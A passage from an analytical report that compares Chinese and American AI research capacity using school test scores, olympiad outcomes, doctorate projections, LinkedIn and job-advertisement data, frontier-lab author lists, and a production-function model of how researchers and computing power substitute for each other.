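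A 10 percent difference in spread is realistic. In science, 36 percent of students in the four provinces were high performers and 3 percent were low performers. With a mean of 597 and PISA's usual cut-offs of about 633 and 410, both percentages imply a standard deviation of about 100. OECD's *The State of Global Education, according to PISA* names the United States as one of the two places with the widest gap between high and low scorers in science, so the American spread is probably larger. But scores across all of China, including its poor provinces, would almost certainly be more spread out than scores in four rich ones. 财新网's *第九轮PISA测评* (2026) also reports that the gap in mathematics scores among Chinese students has widened.

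PISA can't settle the matter directly. Only about one student in 3.5 million is five standard deviations above the mean, so a sample of 12,000 will almost never include one, and the questions are too easy to identify one anyway. Nobody knows whether scores still follow a normal curve that far out. The right threshold for AI research is also unknown, but it is probably well below five standard deviations, since about 25,000 people wrote papers for NeurIPS 2025 alone. At three standard deviations, A would lead by 3.5 to 1 even with the narrower spread. Population is therefore a better reason than average scores to expect many Chinese researchers.

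### What olympiad scores predict

Mathematics olympiads test the very strongest students. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest in which each country enters up to six secondary school students, who can each score up to 42 points on six problems. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) traced all 4,710 people who took part between 1981 and 2000, using records of mathematics doctorates, publications and prizes. About 22 percent had earned a doctorate in mathematics.

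Among participants from the same country and year, each extra point was associated with a one-percentage-point higher chance of a mathematics doctorate, 2.6 percent more publications and 4.3 percent more citations. Ten points, slightly less than one standard deviation, corresponds to a rise in the chance of a doctorate from 22 to about 32 percent. Scores on the harder problems predicted later success better than scores on the easier ones. Gold medallists with a mathematics doctorate were 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the field's most famous prize, as people with doctorates from the ten leading departments. That ratio is based on very few winners, about nine participants or 0.2 percent of the total. The medal also goes only to mathematicians under about 40, which favours people who start early.

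A later study, *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024), matched 37,244 participants in five science olympiads to the winners of 126 major science prizes. Former participants were 5 percent of the winners between 2010 and 2023, and one in 56 gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) had won one of the prizes. Participants in the informatics olympiad, a programming contest that might seem the most relevant to AI, won only 10 prizes, compared with about 88 for IMO participants. Of the 100 best performers in 2000, 46 percent of those from informatics and 65 percent of those from mathematics later earned a doctorate.

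The informatics olympiad is 30 years younger than the mathematical olympiad, so its participants have had less time to win prizes. Good programmers can also join companies without a doctorate, and prizes and doctorates don't measure their work there. Agarwal and colleagues mention that Greg Brockman, Wojciech Zaremba and John Schulman, who were on OpenAI's founding team, took part in olympiads. These examples illustrate the kind of career that the study's measures leave out, but three cases can't show how common such careers are.

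These results are good evidence that problem-solving ability at 18 predicts research in mathematics, but a national team's score is not a good measure of a country's future researchers. China and the United States each send six students, although China has far more to choose from. The score reflects the best six and their training, not how many others are nearly as good.

The country where talented students grow up also affects how many of them become researchers. Participants from low-income countries produced 34 percent fewer mathematics publications and received 56 percent fewer citations than participants from rich countries with the same score. They were also 16 percentage points less likely to earn a mathematics doctorate. Agarwal and Gaule couldn't establish why. They suggest weaker universities and better-paid work as possible causes, and they can't rule out that students in poorer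 countries train harder for the contest and so score above their ability. The gap has probably shrunk for China, because the country was much poorer when these students competed.

### Testing university students

University students are closer to research than 15-year-olds, and Prashant Loyalka, an education researcher at Stanford, has led the largest direct comparisons of university students' skills. The first covered computer science students in their final year. Stanford News' *Computer science college seniors in U.S. outperform peers* (2019) gives the samples as 678 students in China, 364 in India, 551 in Russia and 6,847 in the United States. The two-hour test, designed by the American non-profit Educational Testing Service (ETS), covered programming, algorithms, software engineering and similar subjects. Students took it in the language of their classes, according to Campus Technology's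 *U.S. College Seniors Beat Peers from China, India, Russia on CS Exam* (2019).

American students scored between 0.76 and 0.88 standard deviations higher than those in the other three countries, so the average American outscored about 80 percent of them. Students at elite American universities outscored students at elite universities in the other countries by 0.85 standard deviations. Students at ordinary American universities matched the elite students of the other countries. The American lead remained when the team counted only the 89 percent of the American sample who named only English as their best language, so foreign students didn't account for it.

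The American and foreign scores were collected differently, which weakens the comparison. The World Bank's *Who Trains the Best Computer Scientists?*, written by some of the study's co-authors, explains that the team sampled classes and tested students itself in China, India and Russia, but used existing ETS data for the United States. American departments give the test for their own purposes, so their students may have tried harder than students who took it for a research project. ETS also wrote the test for American courses, although the team chose foreign programmes with similar content. These differences could explain part of the gap but, given its size, probably not most of it.

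Under the tail formula, if the spreads are equal and the gap is 0.85 standard deviations, about 12.5 percent of American students are more than two standard deviations above the Chinese mean, compared with 2.3 percent of Chinese students. China would need 5.5 times as many computer science graduates to have an equal number at that level. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, counted nearly 2 million first degrees in science and engineering in China in 2020 and just under 900,000 in the United States, a ratio of about 2.2 (ITIF 2025). If the ratio is similar in computer science, the formula predicts that the United States produced most of the best researchers from those classes, which can be checked against later data.

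The test did not predict how well Chinese graduates would do in AI research. Someone who was a final-year student in 2019 could have been finishing a doctorate by NeurIPS 2025, where 57 percent of the authors Carnegie traced had a Chinese first degree. The test may have missed skills that machine learning research needs, such as more mathematics, and the best Chinese students may have caught up in graduate school. The number of doctoral students probably mattered too. Between 2016 and 2019, the number of students starting doctorates in science, engineering, agriculture and medicine at Chinese universities rose by nearly 40 percent. The average graduate's skills can matter a great deal for diffusion capacity and still be a poor guide to who writes the leading papers.

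*STEM Student Learning across Countries* (Loyalka, Liu and Chirikov, 2021) summarises Loyalka's second study, which followed students over time. It tested more than 30,000 computer science and electrical engineering students in China, India and Russia, and used ETS data on critical thinking for the United States. First-year students in China matched Americans in critical thinking and scored higher in mathematics and physics than those in India and Russia. Over four years the Americans improved in critical thinking, while students in China, India and Russia made no gains or got worse. In mathematics, Indian and Russian students gained in their first two years but Chinese students did not. Elite universities in all three countries admitted stronger students, but their students did not improve more than those at other universities.

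Loyalka's explanation, in Times Higher Education's *Many science courses 'fail to improve critical thinking'*, is that Chinese students had less reason to study because they were almost certain to pass their classes. Another possibility is that older students put less effort into a test that doesn't count, and that this effect is stronger in China than in the United States. Some of the measured decline would then be in effort rather than skill.

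Other evidence on Chinese students is mixed. *Critical thinking skills of Chinese students* (Qu, Chang and Fan, 2026) pooled 79 studies that used a different test, with 8,860 participants. On average, the students answered 43 percent of the questions correctly. Qu and colleagues stress that this is below the midpoint, but the test's manual classes it as moderate. Scores did not differ significantly by year of study, which fits Loyalka's finding that Chinese students don't improve. But the pooled studies have no American comparison group, and Qu and colleagues also cite one study in which 1,042 students at top Chinese universities outscored Americans on the ETS critical thinking test.

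Some of China's strongest students also take courses whose effects hardly show in a national average. In *John Hopcroft's views on China's education*, Zhao and Hu (2020) interviewed the American computer scientist and Turing Award winner, who chairs the "Turing Class" at Peking University and has spent a decade helping Shanghai Jiao Tong University improve its teaching. A few hundred students a year in such programmes could noticeably change the number of leading researchers without affecting the results from a national sample of 678.

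### Counting degrees and projecting doctorates

Doctorates are even closer to research, and governments record them. In a 2021 study for CSET, *China is Fast Outpacing U.S. STEM PhD Growth*, Zwetsloot, Corrigan and colleagues projected that in 2025 Chinese universities would award 77,179 doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and American universities would award 39,959.

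In recent years, about 93 students in China graduated for every 100 who had entered a STEM doctoral programme six years earlier. Chinese universities admitted 83,134 such students in 2019, which gives a projection of about 77,000 graduates in 2025. American data on entrants were less complete, so Zwetsloot and colleagues assumed that the number of doctorates, 33,759 in 2019, would grow by 2.85 percent a year, the recent growth rate of new enrolments.

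The comparison between Chinese and American doctorates depends on which fields and students are counted. With the health sciences included, China awarded 49,498 doctorates in 2019 and the United States 33,759. When the count included social sciences and excluded most health fields, the United States led by 43,398 to 41,890. Excluding foreign students at American universities, who earned about 42 percent of American STEM doctorates, raises China's projected lead for 2025 to more than three to one. That count understates what American universities add to the United States' research capacity, because most foreign graduates have stayed in the country.

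ITIF's count for 2022 allows a partial check of the projection. ITIF doesn't specify which fields the count covers, so the table compares it with two versions of the projection. The second is an estimate for 2022 that assumes steady growth between the 2019 count and the 2025 projection.

| Doctorates in 2022 | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection with health sciences | 55,396 | 36,728 | 1.51 |
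| Projection without health sciences | about 48,500 | about 33,000 | 1.47 |
| ITIF's count | 50,970 | 33,820 | 1.51 |

If ITIF included health sciences, both countries fell about 8 percent short of the projection, perhaps because the pandemic delayed graduations, but if it left them out, both slightly exceeded it. It seems more likely that ITIF left them out, because otherwise Chinese doctorates would have grown only 3 percent in three years, even though the number of students entering six years earlier had grown by 13 percent. Either way, the projected ratio between the countries was nearly right.

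The check for the United States is rougher. *Reimagining STEM Doctoral Training* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) reports just under 46,000 American science and engineering doctorates in 2024. The CSET projection that includes social sciences implies about 48,500, so the real figure was about 5 percent lower if the definitions match. The predicted two-to-one Chinese lead in 2025 is harder to judge from the 2022 result, because that lead depends on the unusually large classes that entered from 2017 onwards.

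The quality of doctoral graduates is harder to project than their number. About 43 percent of China's doctoral graduates in 2019 came from the 42 universities in the top tier of its "Double First Class" programme, and 79 percent came from universities run by the central government. Most of the recent growth also came from these stronger institutions. But some studies suggest that most Chinese doctoral graduates go on to jobs with little or no research. Zwetsloot and colleagues point out that fewer than half of American doctoral graduates do research either.

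All of these totals also cover far more than AI, so an agronomist adds as much to the count as a specialist in language models. Counting only degrees with "artificial intelligence" in the name may not solve this, because names can change faster than teaching. China's Ministry of Education approved the first 35 undergraduate AI majors in 2019, and by 2021 it had approved 345. Universities can't have hired enough AI lecturers for ten times as many programmes in two years, so many of the new majors must have relied on existing staff and courses in computer science and automation. The first students graduated in 2023. A chart of Chinese AI graduates would show a leap in that year and the next, even if most of those students would otherwise have earned a computer science degree with much the same content.

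### How far ahead education data can forecast

Analysts can use doctoral enrolments to forecast doctorates about six years ahead, because the future graduates are already enrolled. The CSET projection did well for this reason. Forecasting AI researchers also requires the share of graduates who choose AI and the share who work in the country afterwards. Suppose country A awards 77,000 STEM doctorates a year and country B awards 40,000. If 3 percent of A's graduates and 6 percent of B's go into AI, A gains 2,310 AI researchers and B gains 2,400. Country A then has no lead in new AI researchers despite awarding nearly twice as many doctorates, even before counting emigration. Students can change fields quickly when salaries rise, so the share choosing AI may shift more in six years than the total number of doctorates.

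First-degree counts and final-year skills are indicators of research eight or ten years later, and the computer science test has already been misleading once over about six years. School scores are indicators of research at least 12 years later, and they have been less reliable. Japan and South Korea have scored well above the United States in mathematics in every round of PISA, but American institutions have produced far more of the leading AI research, partly by recruiting people educated in other countries. High scores on school tests may be nearly necessary for a country that relies on its own graduates, as China mostly does, but they can't show which country its best students will work in.

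The students who put Shanghai first in 2009 are now about 32, old enough to have finished doctorates and published. PISA doesn't release their names, so nobody can trace them individually as Agarwal and Gaule traced the olympiad participants. An analyst could still count the AI researchers of that age who went to school in Shanghai and compare the number with other provinces and countries. That would be a first test of how well the Chinese scores worked as a forecast.

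## Job postings, professional profiles and company staff lists

Hiring data reflect current AI work more closely than school tests or degrees do, because they describe people who already have jobs or whom employers want to hire. Most figures come from job advertisements, LinkedIn profiles or government employment surveys. These sources cover millions of people, most of whom use AI but do not research it. Company staff lists include the people who build frontier models, though each list covers only a few hundred people.

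### Keywords in job advertisements

Lightcast, a company that sells labour-market data, collects online job advertisements and searches them for more than 300 AI skills. Lightcast's *How Can We Understand AI?* defines an AI job as any job that requires at least one of these skills. Stanford HAI publishes the resulting share of AI jobs for 22 places, and the table shows some of them.

| Place | AI jobs as a share of all advertisements, 2025 |
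|---|---|
| Singapore | 4.7% |
| Hong Kong | 3.5% |
| Luxembourg | 3.4% |
| Spain | 3.3% |
| Canada | 3.0% |
| United States | 2.6% |
| Chile | 2.4% |
| United Kingdom | 1.9% |
| Switzerland | 1.6% |
| Germany | 1.1% |
| France | 1.0% |

This would be a strange ranking of research capacity, because it puts Chile ahead of Britain, where DeepMind is based, and of Switzerland, which has more AI authors and inventors per inhabitant than any other country in Zeki's data. Within the United States, it puts Washington, D.C. (6.2 percent) and Delaware (4.4 percent) ahead of California (4.3 percent).

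The keyword rule explains much of this. Stanford HAI's full published list includes reinforcement learning and PyTorch, a standard tool for training models, but also ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Amazon Alexa, "interactive kiosk" and "screen reader", the software that reads text aloud to blind users. An advertisement for an office manager who knows Copilot therefore counts the same as one for a scientist who will train a language model. The series also leaves out jobs that employers don't advertise online, according to Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026), which republishes it. That probably matters for frontier laboratories, which often approach the people they want directly.

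Stanford HAI's other figures give a rough idea of how many of these jobs involve building models. California had 170,881 AI advertisements in 2025, or 17.18 percent of the American total, which implies a total of about 995,000. Python, which nearly everyone uses to train models, appeared in 258,674 of them, or 26 percent. Unless many employers leave Python out because they take it for granted, at most about a quarter of the advertisements were for people who build models. Lightcast's group of neural network skills, which includes deep learning, appeared in 0.20 percent of all American job advertisements, or about one in 13 AI advertisements. Many of those jobs would still involve applying known methods rather than inventing new ones.

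Changes over time are hard to interpret because employers' vocabulary changes too. The number of American advertisements that mention "agentic AI" rose from 151 in 2024 to 16,541 in 2025. Some of that is new work, and some is probably existing work on chatbots and automation under a new name. Lightcast also updates its list of skills every year and added 24 for the latest edition.

Job advertisements are better evidence of diffusion capacity than of research capacity. In one year, the AI share of American advertisements rose from 7.8 to 13.2 percent in the information sector, from 3.4 to 4.7 percent in manufacturing and from 0.8 to 1.3 percent in transport and warehousing. Ding's theory is about this kind of spread into ordinary industries. However, an advertisement shows only that an employer wants the skill.

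### Official occupation statistics

Government surveys don't depend on the wording of advertisements, because they ask employers how many people they employ in each occupation. But the occupations don't match the field. The American classification has categories for computer and information research scientists, data scientists and software developers, but none for AI researchers. Someone who trains language models could be in any of these categories, and the research category also includes people who work on databases or cryptography. The government revises the classification only about once a decade, so new kinds of work stay in old categories for years.

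Readers can easily mistake commercial estimates for official counts. CBRE, a property company, put the number of AI-skilled workers in the United States and Canada at 751,000 in June 2026, 45 percent more than a year earlier. The State of AI, a website about the industry, traced the figure to CBRE's analysis of LinkedIn profiles. The figure doesn't come from payroll records or the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

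### What LinkedIn members declare

LinkedIn has more than 1.3 billion members, who enter their own skills, jobs and locations. For the 2026 survey, it counted as AI talent anyone who listed at least two AI engineering skills or had ever held an AI job, such as machine learning engineer or data scientist. *LinkedIn data*, a method note on the OECD's AI site, defines AI talent more narrowly, as people who currently hold an AI job. A country's share of AI talent could therefore differ between the survey and the OECD site even if both used the same profiles.

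The table shows three of the measures that LinkedIn supplied to Stanford HAI for 2025.

| Measure | Highest country | United States | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI talent as a share of LinkedIn members | Israel, 2.1% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Growth in AI hiring relative to all hiring | Indonesia, 32% | 9% | 4% |
| Net migration of AI talent per 10,000 members | Luxembourg, 5.2 | 1.2 | −1.3 |

The migration figures are rough. India's figure comes from a second chart in the same survey, which gives 7.8 for Luxembourg and 0.9 for the United States. Luxembourg leads partly because it is small. It has fewer than 700,000 inhabitants, so its net gain of 5.2 per 10,000 members is probably about 360 people at most.

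CBRE's total of 751,000 for the United States and Canada depends heavily on its definition, which includes only LinkedIn members in technology occupations who also declared AI skills. If LinkedIn has roughly 250 million American members, 0.9 percent of them is more than 2 million people, about three times CBRE's total for both countries.

### The gap where China should be

LinkedIn closed its networking service in mainland China in 2021, and in 2023 it closed the jobs-only app that had replaced it. Neither LinkedIn's main sample of 48 places nor Lightcast's series of 22 includes the mainland. Both include Hong Kong, but hiring in a financial centre of about 7.5 million people is a poor guide to hiring in Beijing or Hangzhou.

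The gap also affects the figures for other countries. LinkedIn records a migration when a member changes the location on their profile. A researcher who moves from Seattle to Hangzhou has little reason to update a profile on a site that no longer operates there, so LinkedIn may still count them in the American total. LinkedIn's figure therefore probably overstates net migration to the United States, and Zeki's data have a similar problem.

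In China, the professional network Maimai, which is popular with technology workers, and recruitment sites such as Zhaopin and BOSS Zhipin publish reports on AI vacancies, advertised pay and the number of job seekers per vacancy among their users. These reports can show that specialists are scarce, but not how many there are. One job seeker for every two vacancies could mean 1,000 people and 2,000 jobs, or 100,000 people and 200,000 jobs. Each platform also chooses which job titles count as AI. The platforms sell recruitment services, so they benefit when employers think talent is hard to find.

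Growth rates from Maimai and Lightcast are not comparable. Applying one translated keyword list to job advertisements from both countries could make them comparable, but the result would still describe demand for AI skills in general rather than research.

### India at the top and the bottom

India ranks first in the world on relative skill penetration, LinkedIn's best-known AI measure. Stanford HAI gives India a score of 2.95, the United States 2.02 and Germany 1.83, where 1 is the global average. In Zeki's data, India also had the largest net loss of AI authors and inventors of any country in 2025. ThePrint's *India leads in AI talent, but also brain drain & anxiety* (2026), an Indian news article on the survey, reports both findings and says that India has more workers who list AI skills than any other nation.

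The skill measure doesn't show that, because it doesn't count workers. LinkedIn starts with an occupation, such as software engineer, and finds the 50 skills most characteristic of it in each country. It gives more weight to skills that are common in that occupation and rare in others, so that Microsoft Word, for example, drops out. It then works out what share of the 50 are AI skills. If o stands for an occupation and s for that share, a country's score is

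Σ s(o, country) / Σ s(o, world),

where both sums cover the same occupations.

If software engineering were the only occupation, and 2 of its 50 characteristic skills worldwide were AI skills but 6 of the 50 in India were, India's score would be (6/50)/(2/50) = 3. The score would be the same whether India had ten thousand software engineers or five million. The calculation also pools skills that members added between 2015 and 2025, so the score doesn't describe 2025 alone.

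India ranks twelfth by the share of members who count as AI talent, which depends on how many such members there are. It ranks first on another measure from the same company's data.

India's high skill score may partly reflect its large software industry, where many engineers probably use AI tools more than engineers elsewhere. But recruiters search profiles by keyword, so people who compete hard for jobs have a reason to list every skill they can. LinkedIn also covers less than 40 percent of India's workforce, below the minimum it normally requires of a country, and the Indians who join may be unusually keen to advertise their skills. American computer science students far outscored Indian ones in Loyalka's comparison, which makes it doubtful that Indian engineers are more skilled in any strong sense.

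The size of India's research community also suggests that LinkedIn's measure mostly counts users of AI. If LinkedIn has roughly 150 million members in India, about 1.5 million of them count as AI talent, or 30 for each of the 50,460 AI authors and inventors Zeki found there. The same calculation gives about 10 for the United States. Stanford HAI also reports that 18.5 percent of India's authors and inventors have a doctorate, compared with 42 percent in the United States.

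The two migration figures differ even more. LinkedIn's rate of −1.3 per 10,000 members would mean a net loss of about 19,000 people a year, more than ninety times Zeki's 203. LinkedIn mostly counts engineers who emigrate, while Zeki counts people who publish research, release models or share data.

ThePrint also wrote that India sends more AI researchers abroad than any other country. Zeki's figure is a net flow and leaves out China, so it can't show which country sends the most. India lost more than twice as many people as Canada, but it also has more researchers. In 2025, India lost about 0.4 percent of its authors and inventors, and Canada lost about 0.3 percent.

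India's high skill score is therefore compatible with its loss of researchers. The country can have very many engineers who know AI tools, which would help diffusion, and a much smaller research community that loses a few more people each year than it gains.

### The people behind DeepSeek's models

Companies that publish a paper on a new model often name everyone who contributed, so analysts can look up their careers. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, did this for five papers that the Chinese company DeepSeek released between January 2024 and early 2025. They took each author's past institutions from OpenAlex, the catalogue that Stanford HAI uses to count papers. The Hoover Institution published their update, which added two more papers, in June 2026.

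| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known institutions | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever at an American institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

More than half of the authors with known careers had never worked or studied outside China. In the first study, 49 authors had spent time in the United States, 31 of them for only one year. Zegart and Johnston conclude that China can now produce frontier researchers without American training, and that export controls can't address this.

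The finding about training is probably right, but the numbers are less certain than they look. The update has no institutions for 85 of the 356 authors. If all 85 had spent their whole careers in China, the share of authors who had done so would be 65 percent, and if none had, it would be 41 percent. The higher end is more likely, because the ten authors whom OpenAlex listed without an institution in the first study averaged only 4.4 papers each. They were probably junior staff, who have had less time to go abroad.

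Not all the authors are researchers, either. DeepSeek's paper on its V3 model names 197 people, of whom 148 worked only in research and engineering. Another 30 labelled data, 17 worked in business and compliance, and two had mixed roles. An author list may also include honorary authors, such as a manager named out of courtesy. DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model marks only 18 of its 194 authors as core contributors.

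According to the update, only ten of the 31 people who worked on every paper had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. If the career records are right, the core of the team may have more foreign experience than the team as a whole.

OpenAlex has probably merged some DeepSeek staff with people in other fields who share their names. It has to decide which papers belong to the same person, which is difficult with Chinese names in Roman letters because many people share them. The American institutions in the first study include Boston Children's Hospital, Pfizer and a fuel cell company. Zegart and Johnston describe DeepSeek's founder, Wenfeng Liang, as moving repeatedly between China and the United States, though he studied at Zhejiang University and built his companies in Hangzhou. For another author, Zhenda Xie, they list eight years at the University of California, Los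 Angeles, and an affiliation with Optica, a society for optics researchers.

Mistakes of this kind mostly add foreign institutions and citations to a person's record. The true share of authors who never left China is probably higher than 54 percent, and the number with American experience is probably lower than 80. The update also reports that authors with American experience were the most accomplished, with an average of 4,108 citations. Part of that lead could also be an error, since a junior engineer who shares a name with a senior American professor would be credited with the professor's American career and citations.

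The study would cover only one company even if its records were perfect. Other Chinese laboratories may hire more people from abroad. Moonshot AI's founder, for instance, has an American doctorate.

### GPT-5 and Meta's leaked list

The American lists differ greatly from the conference data. The Economist looked up 483 people who contributed to OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that 15 percent, or about 72 people, had a degree from a Chinese university.

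The NeurIPS 2019 shares imply that about 27 percent of authors at American institutions had a Chinese first degree. OpenAI's figure is only slightly more than half of that, even though it comes from several years later, when Chinese graduates were a larger share of the field.

The difference could be because American universities have many Chinese doctoral students, who write conference papers but don't work on GPT-5. OpenAI may also hire fewer people educated in China, for security or visa reasons. A contributor list can't separate these explanations. Like MacroPolo's origin rule, it also misses people such as Fei-Fei Li who left China before university.

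The evidence about Meta is weaker. In 2025 someone leaked a list of staff at its new "superintelligence" laboratory, which had 44 names according to press reports. The Economist reports that the list described half of them as being from China. Nobody outside the company knows who compiled the list or how they decided where people were from. They could have used birthplace, nationality or first degree, or guessed from surnames.

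Surnames are a poor guide to nationality, because people from Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia and Americans of Chinese descent often share surnames with people from China. If the compiler identified 22 of the 44 people as Chinese by surname, and 9 of those 22 took their first degrees outside China, a count by first degree would give 13 people, or 30 percent, instead of half. Meta's share could therefore be closer to OpenAI's than the published figures suggest. The list covers one team in one summer, so it can't support an estimate for American laboratories in general.

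### A few hundred names and a national total

Staff lists are very small compared with national totals. The 356 DeepSeek authors equal about 0.7 percent of the 51,000 active AI researchers that Digital Science counted in China. The 483 GPT-5 contributors equal about 0.2 percent of Zeki's 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States. Companies choose staff for particular skills, so neither group can be used as a sample to estimate a national share.

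National totals are just as poor a guide to changes at the laboratories. If 50 of the GPT-5 contributors moved to Hangzhou, OpenAI would lose about a tenth of the people on that list, while the American total would fall by 0.02 percent. Every national indicator would look the same the next year. The loss might greatly affect frontier capability if those 50 had rare know-how, or barely affect it if OpenAI could replace them within a few months.

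To track this group, an analyst would need contributor lists from several laboratories in each country. The analyst would also have to separate researchers from other staff and check careers against CVs instead of matching them by name. But companies decide whether to publish the names, and a laboratory that fears losing staff to rivals has good reason not to.

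## How researchers and computing power combine

AI researchers need chips to train models and run experiments, but the headcounts covered so far don't measure how many chips each researcher can use. A country with many researchers and few chips may produce less research than one with fewer researchers and plenty of chips. The size of the difference depends on how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips.

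### A production function for research

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function, a formula that gives the output from any mix of inputs. The version with constant elasticity of substitution is

Y = [aC^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r).

Y is research output, C is computing power, L is the number of researchers, and a is the weight on computing power, between 0 and 1. The formula raises each input to the power r, takes a weighted average, and raises the result to the power 1/r. The value of r determines the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), which measures how easily one input replaces the other. When the elasticity is above 1, a country can make up for a shortage of one input with more of the other. When it is below 1, the scarce input limits output. At an elasticity of 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers. At an elasticity of exactly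 1, r is 0 and the formula becomes C^a × L^(1−a).

Suppose a country has a tenth of its rival's chips and twice its researchers, and a = 0.5. If the rival has one unit of each input, its output is 1 at every elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and the country's output is 1/(0.5/0.1 + 0.5/2) = 1/5.25, or about 0.19. At an elasticity of 1, the country's output is √(0.1 × 2), or about 0.45. At an elasticity of 2, it is (0.5√0.1 + 0.5√2)², or about 0.75. The table also shows the country's output if it then doubles one of its inputs.

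| Elasticity | Output relative to the rival | After doubling researchers | After doubling chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.34 | 0.87 |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power were 0.5, the country's research output would never exceed 0.2 of the rival's, however many researchers it hired. If the elasticity were 2, the country would match the rival once it had about 2.8 times as many researchers as the rival.

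Output also depends on the weight a, which is the percentage by which the rival's output would rise if the rival had 1 percent more chips. The country's output is 0.29 with a = 0.8 and an elasticity of 2, but 0.42 with a = 0.2 and an elasticity of 0.5. So a low elasticity alone doesn't show that a country short of chips is badly off.

How researchers and computing power combine matters when comparing China and the United States. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, by the American think tank IAPS, puts the American share of the world's AI supercomputing capacity at about 75 percent and China's at 15 percent, or one fifth as much. China had 1.19 times as many researchers as the United States at NeurIPS 2025, and about 3.6 times as many active AI researchers by Digital Science's count.

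| Elasticity (a = 0.5) | China's output relative to the United States, NeurIPS ratio | Same, Digital Science ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 1.39 |

The choice of headcount determines which country is ahead if the elasticity is high, but hardly matters if it is low. These outputs are only illustrations, because the computing capacity estimate dates from 2025 or earlier and includes chips that companies use to serve customers.

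### What researchers say limits them

Surveying researchers is one way to find out whether people or chips are scarcer. For *The Main Resource is the Human* (2023), CSET surveyed more than 400 AI researchers. More of them named talent than computing power as important to a project's success, as where they would spend extra money, and as a limit on which projects they took up. They also rejected projects for lack of data more often than for lack of computing power. Academics spent less on computing than industry researchers but reported using similar amounts of hardware, and the two groups were about equally worried about falling behind for lack of it. *Resource Democratization*, a 2024 conference paper by Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues based on the same survey, reports more than 500 participants and reaches much the same conclusion.

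Other survey answers suggest a larger role for computing power. *The AI innovation race*, a summary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, reports that more than three quarters of researchers mentioned insufficient computing power when asked why they had revised a project. A shortage of chips may therefore rarely end a project but still change what people work on. Fifty-nine percent thought computing power had been the main driver of progress over the previous ten years, but only 40 percent expected it to be the main driver over the next ten. CSET cautioned that researchers may overrate the importance of researchers.

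The survey's age is a bigger problem. It was conducted in June and July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, according to the project's public archive, CSET's *Compute Survey 2022*. The archive includes the questionnaire and analysis code but not the raw answers, so outsiders can't check how the few respondents closest to frontier work replied. The published results show that the heaviest users of computing power worried most about getting enough and were more likely to want extra money for it. Musser, the lead author, argued in The Hill that policy should fit the whole field and not "a few important but anomalous language models". That advice was reasonable for policy on AI research in general, but it is a poor guide to frontier capability in 2026, which depends largely on those models.

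The answers also don't show the elasticity. A researcher who would spend an extra dollar on a colleague is saying that a colleague is the better buy at current prices and with the current mix of people and chips. That can be true whether the elasticity is 0.5 or 2. Measuring it requires observing what happens as prices or quantities change.

### Estimates from company spending

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They were interested in whether AI could speed up its own development without more chips, which also depends on the elasticity. They assumed that each company chooses the cheapest mix of computing power and staff for the research it wants to do. If wages rise relative to the price of computing, the company should use more computing power per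 employee, and the size of the shift reveals the elasticity, σ:

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant,

where K is research computing power, H is staff, w is the wage and p is the price of computing. If wages double relative to that price, an elasticity of 0.5 predicts 1.4 times as much computing power per employee, and an elasticity of 2.58 predicts about six times as much.

A regression on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would make people and chips good substitutes. The estimate is high because computing power per employee rose more than in proportion as computing became much cheaper relative to wages. But these companies also learned during the decade that larger models work better, so they would have bought more computing power even at constant prices, and the regression attributes that increase to the price change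 as well.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which researchers need experiments nearly as large as the biggest current model. As models grow, each experiment takes more computing power, and its cost rose faster than wages. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. Their economic model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers and computing power are used in fixed proportions.

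An assumption about the data weakens the second estimate. Companies don't publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. The number of near-frontier experiments a company can run is its research computing power divided by its training computing power, so it never changes in their data, and the data can't show how companies substitute it for another input. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

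Both versions have other weaknesses. The staff counts include sales and operations. The wages are partly guesses based on job advertisements and salary websites. DeepSeek, the only Chinese company, is included only for 2023 and 2024. The method also assumes that a company can buy as much computing power as it likes at the going rate, which is doubtful for a Chinese company under export controls. Changing how Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing lowered the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but this change moved the estimate from above 1 to below 1.

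The country with a tenth of its rival's chips and twice its researchers would produce 82% as much research as the rival if the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, 39% if it is 0.89 and 10% if it is zero. The most direct estimates available are therefore consistent with anything from a tenth to four fifths of the rival's output.

A country with less research effort than its rival may lag less in progress than in effort. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the rate at which algorithms improve depends on research effort raised to a power λ, which is at most 1 because researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. If λ were 0.5 and both countries started with equally good algorithms, a country with 19% of its rival's research effort would improve them at 44% of its rival's speed.

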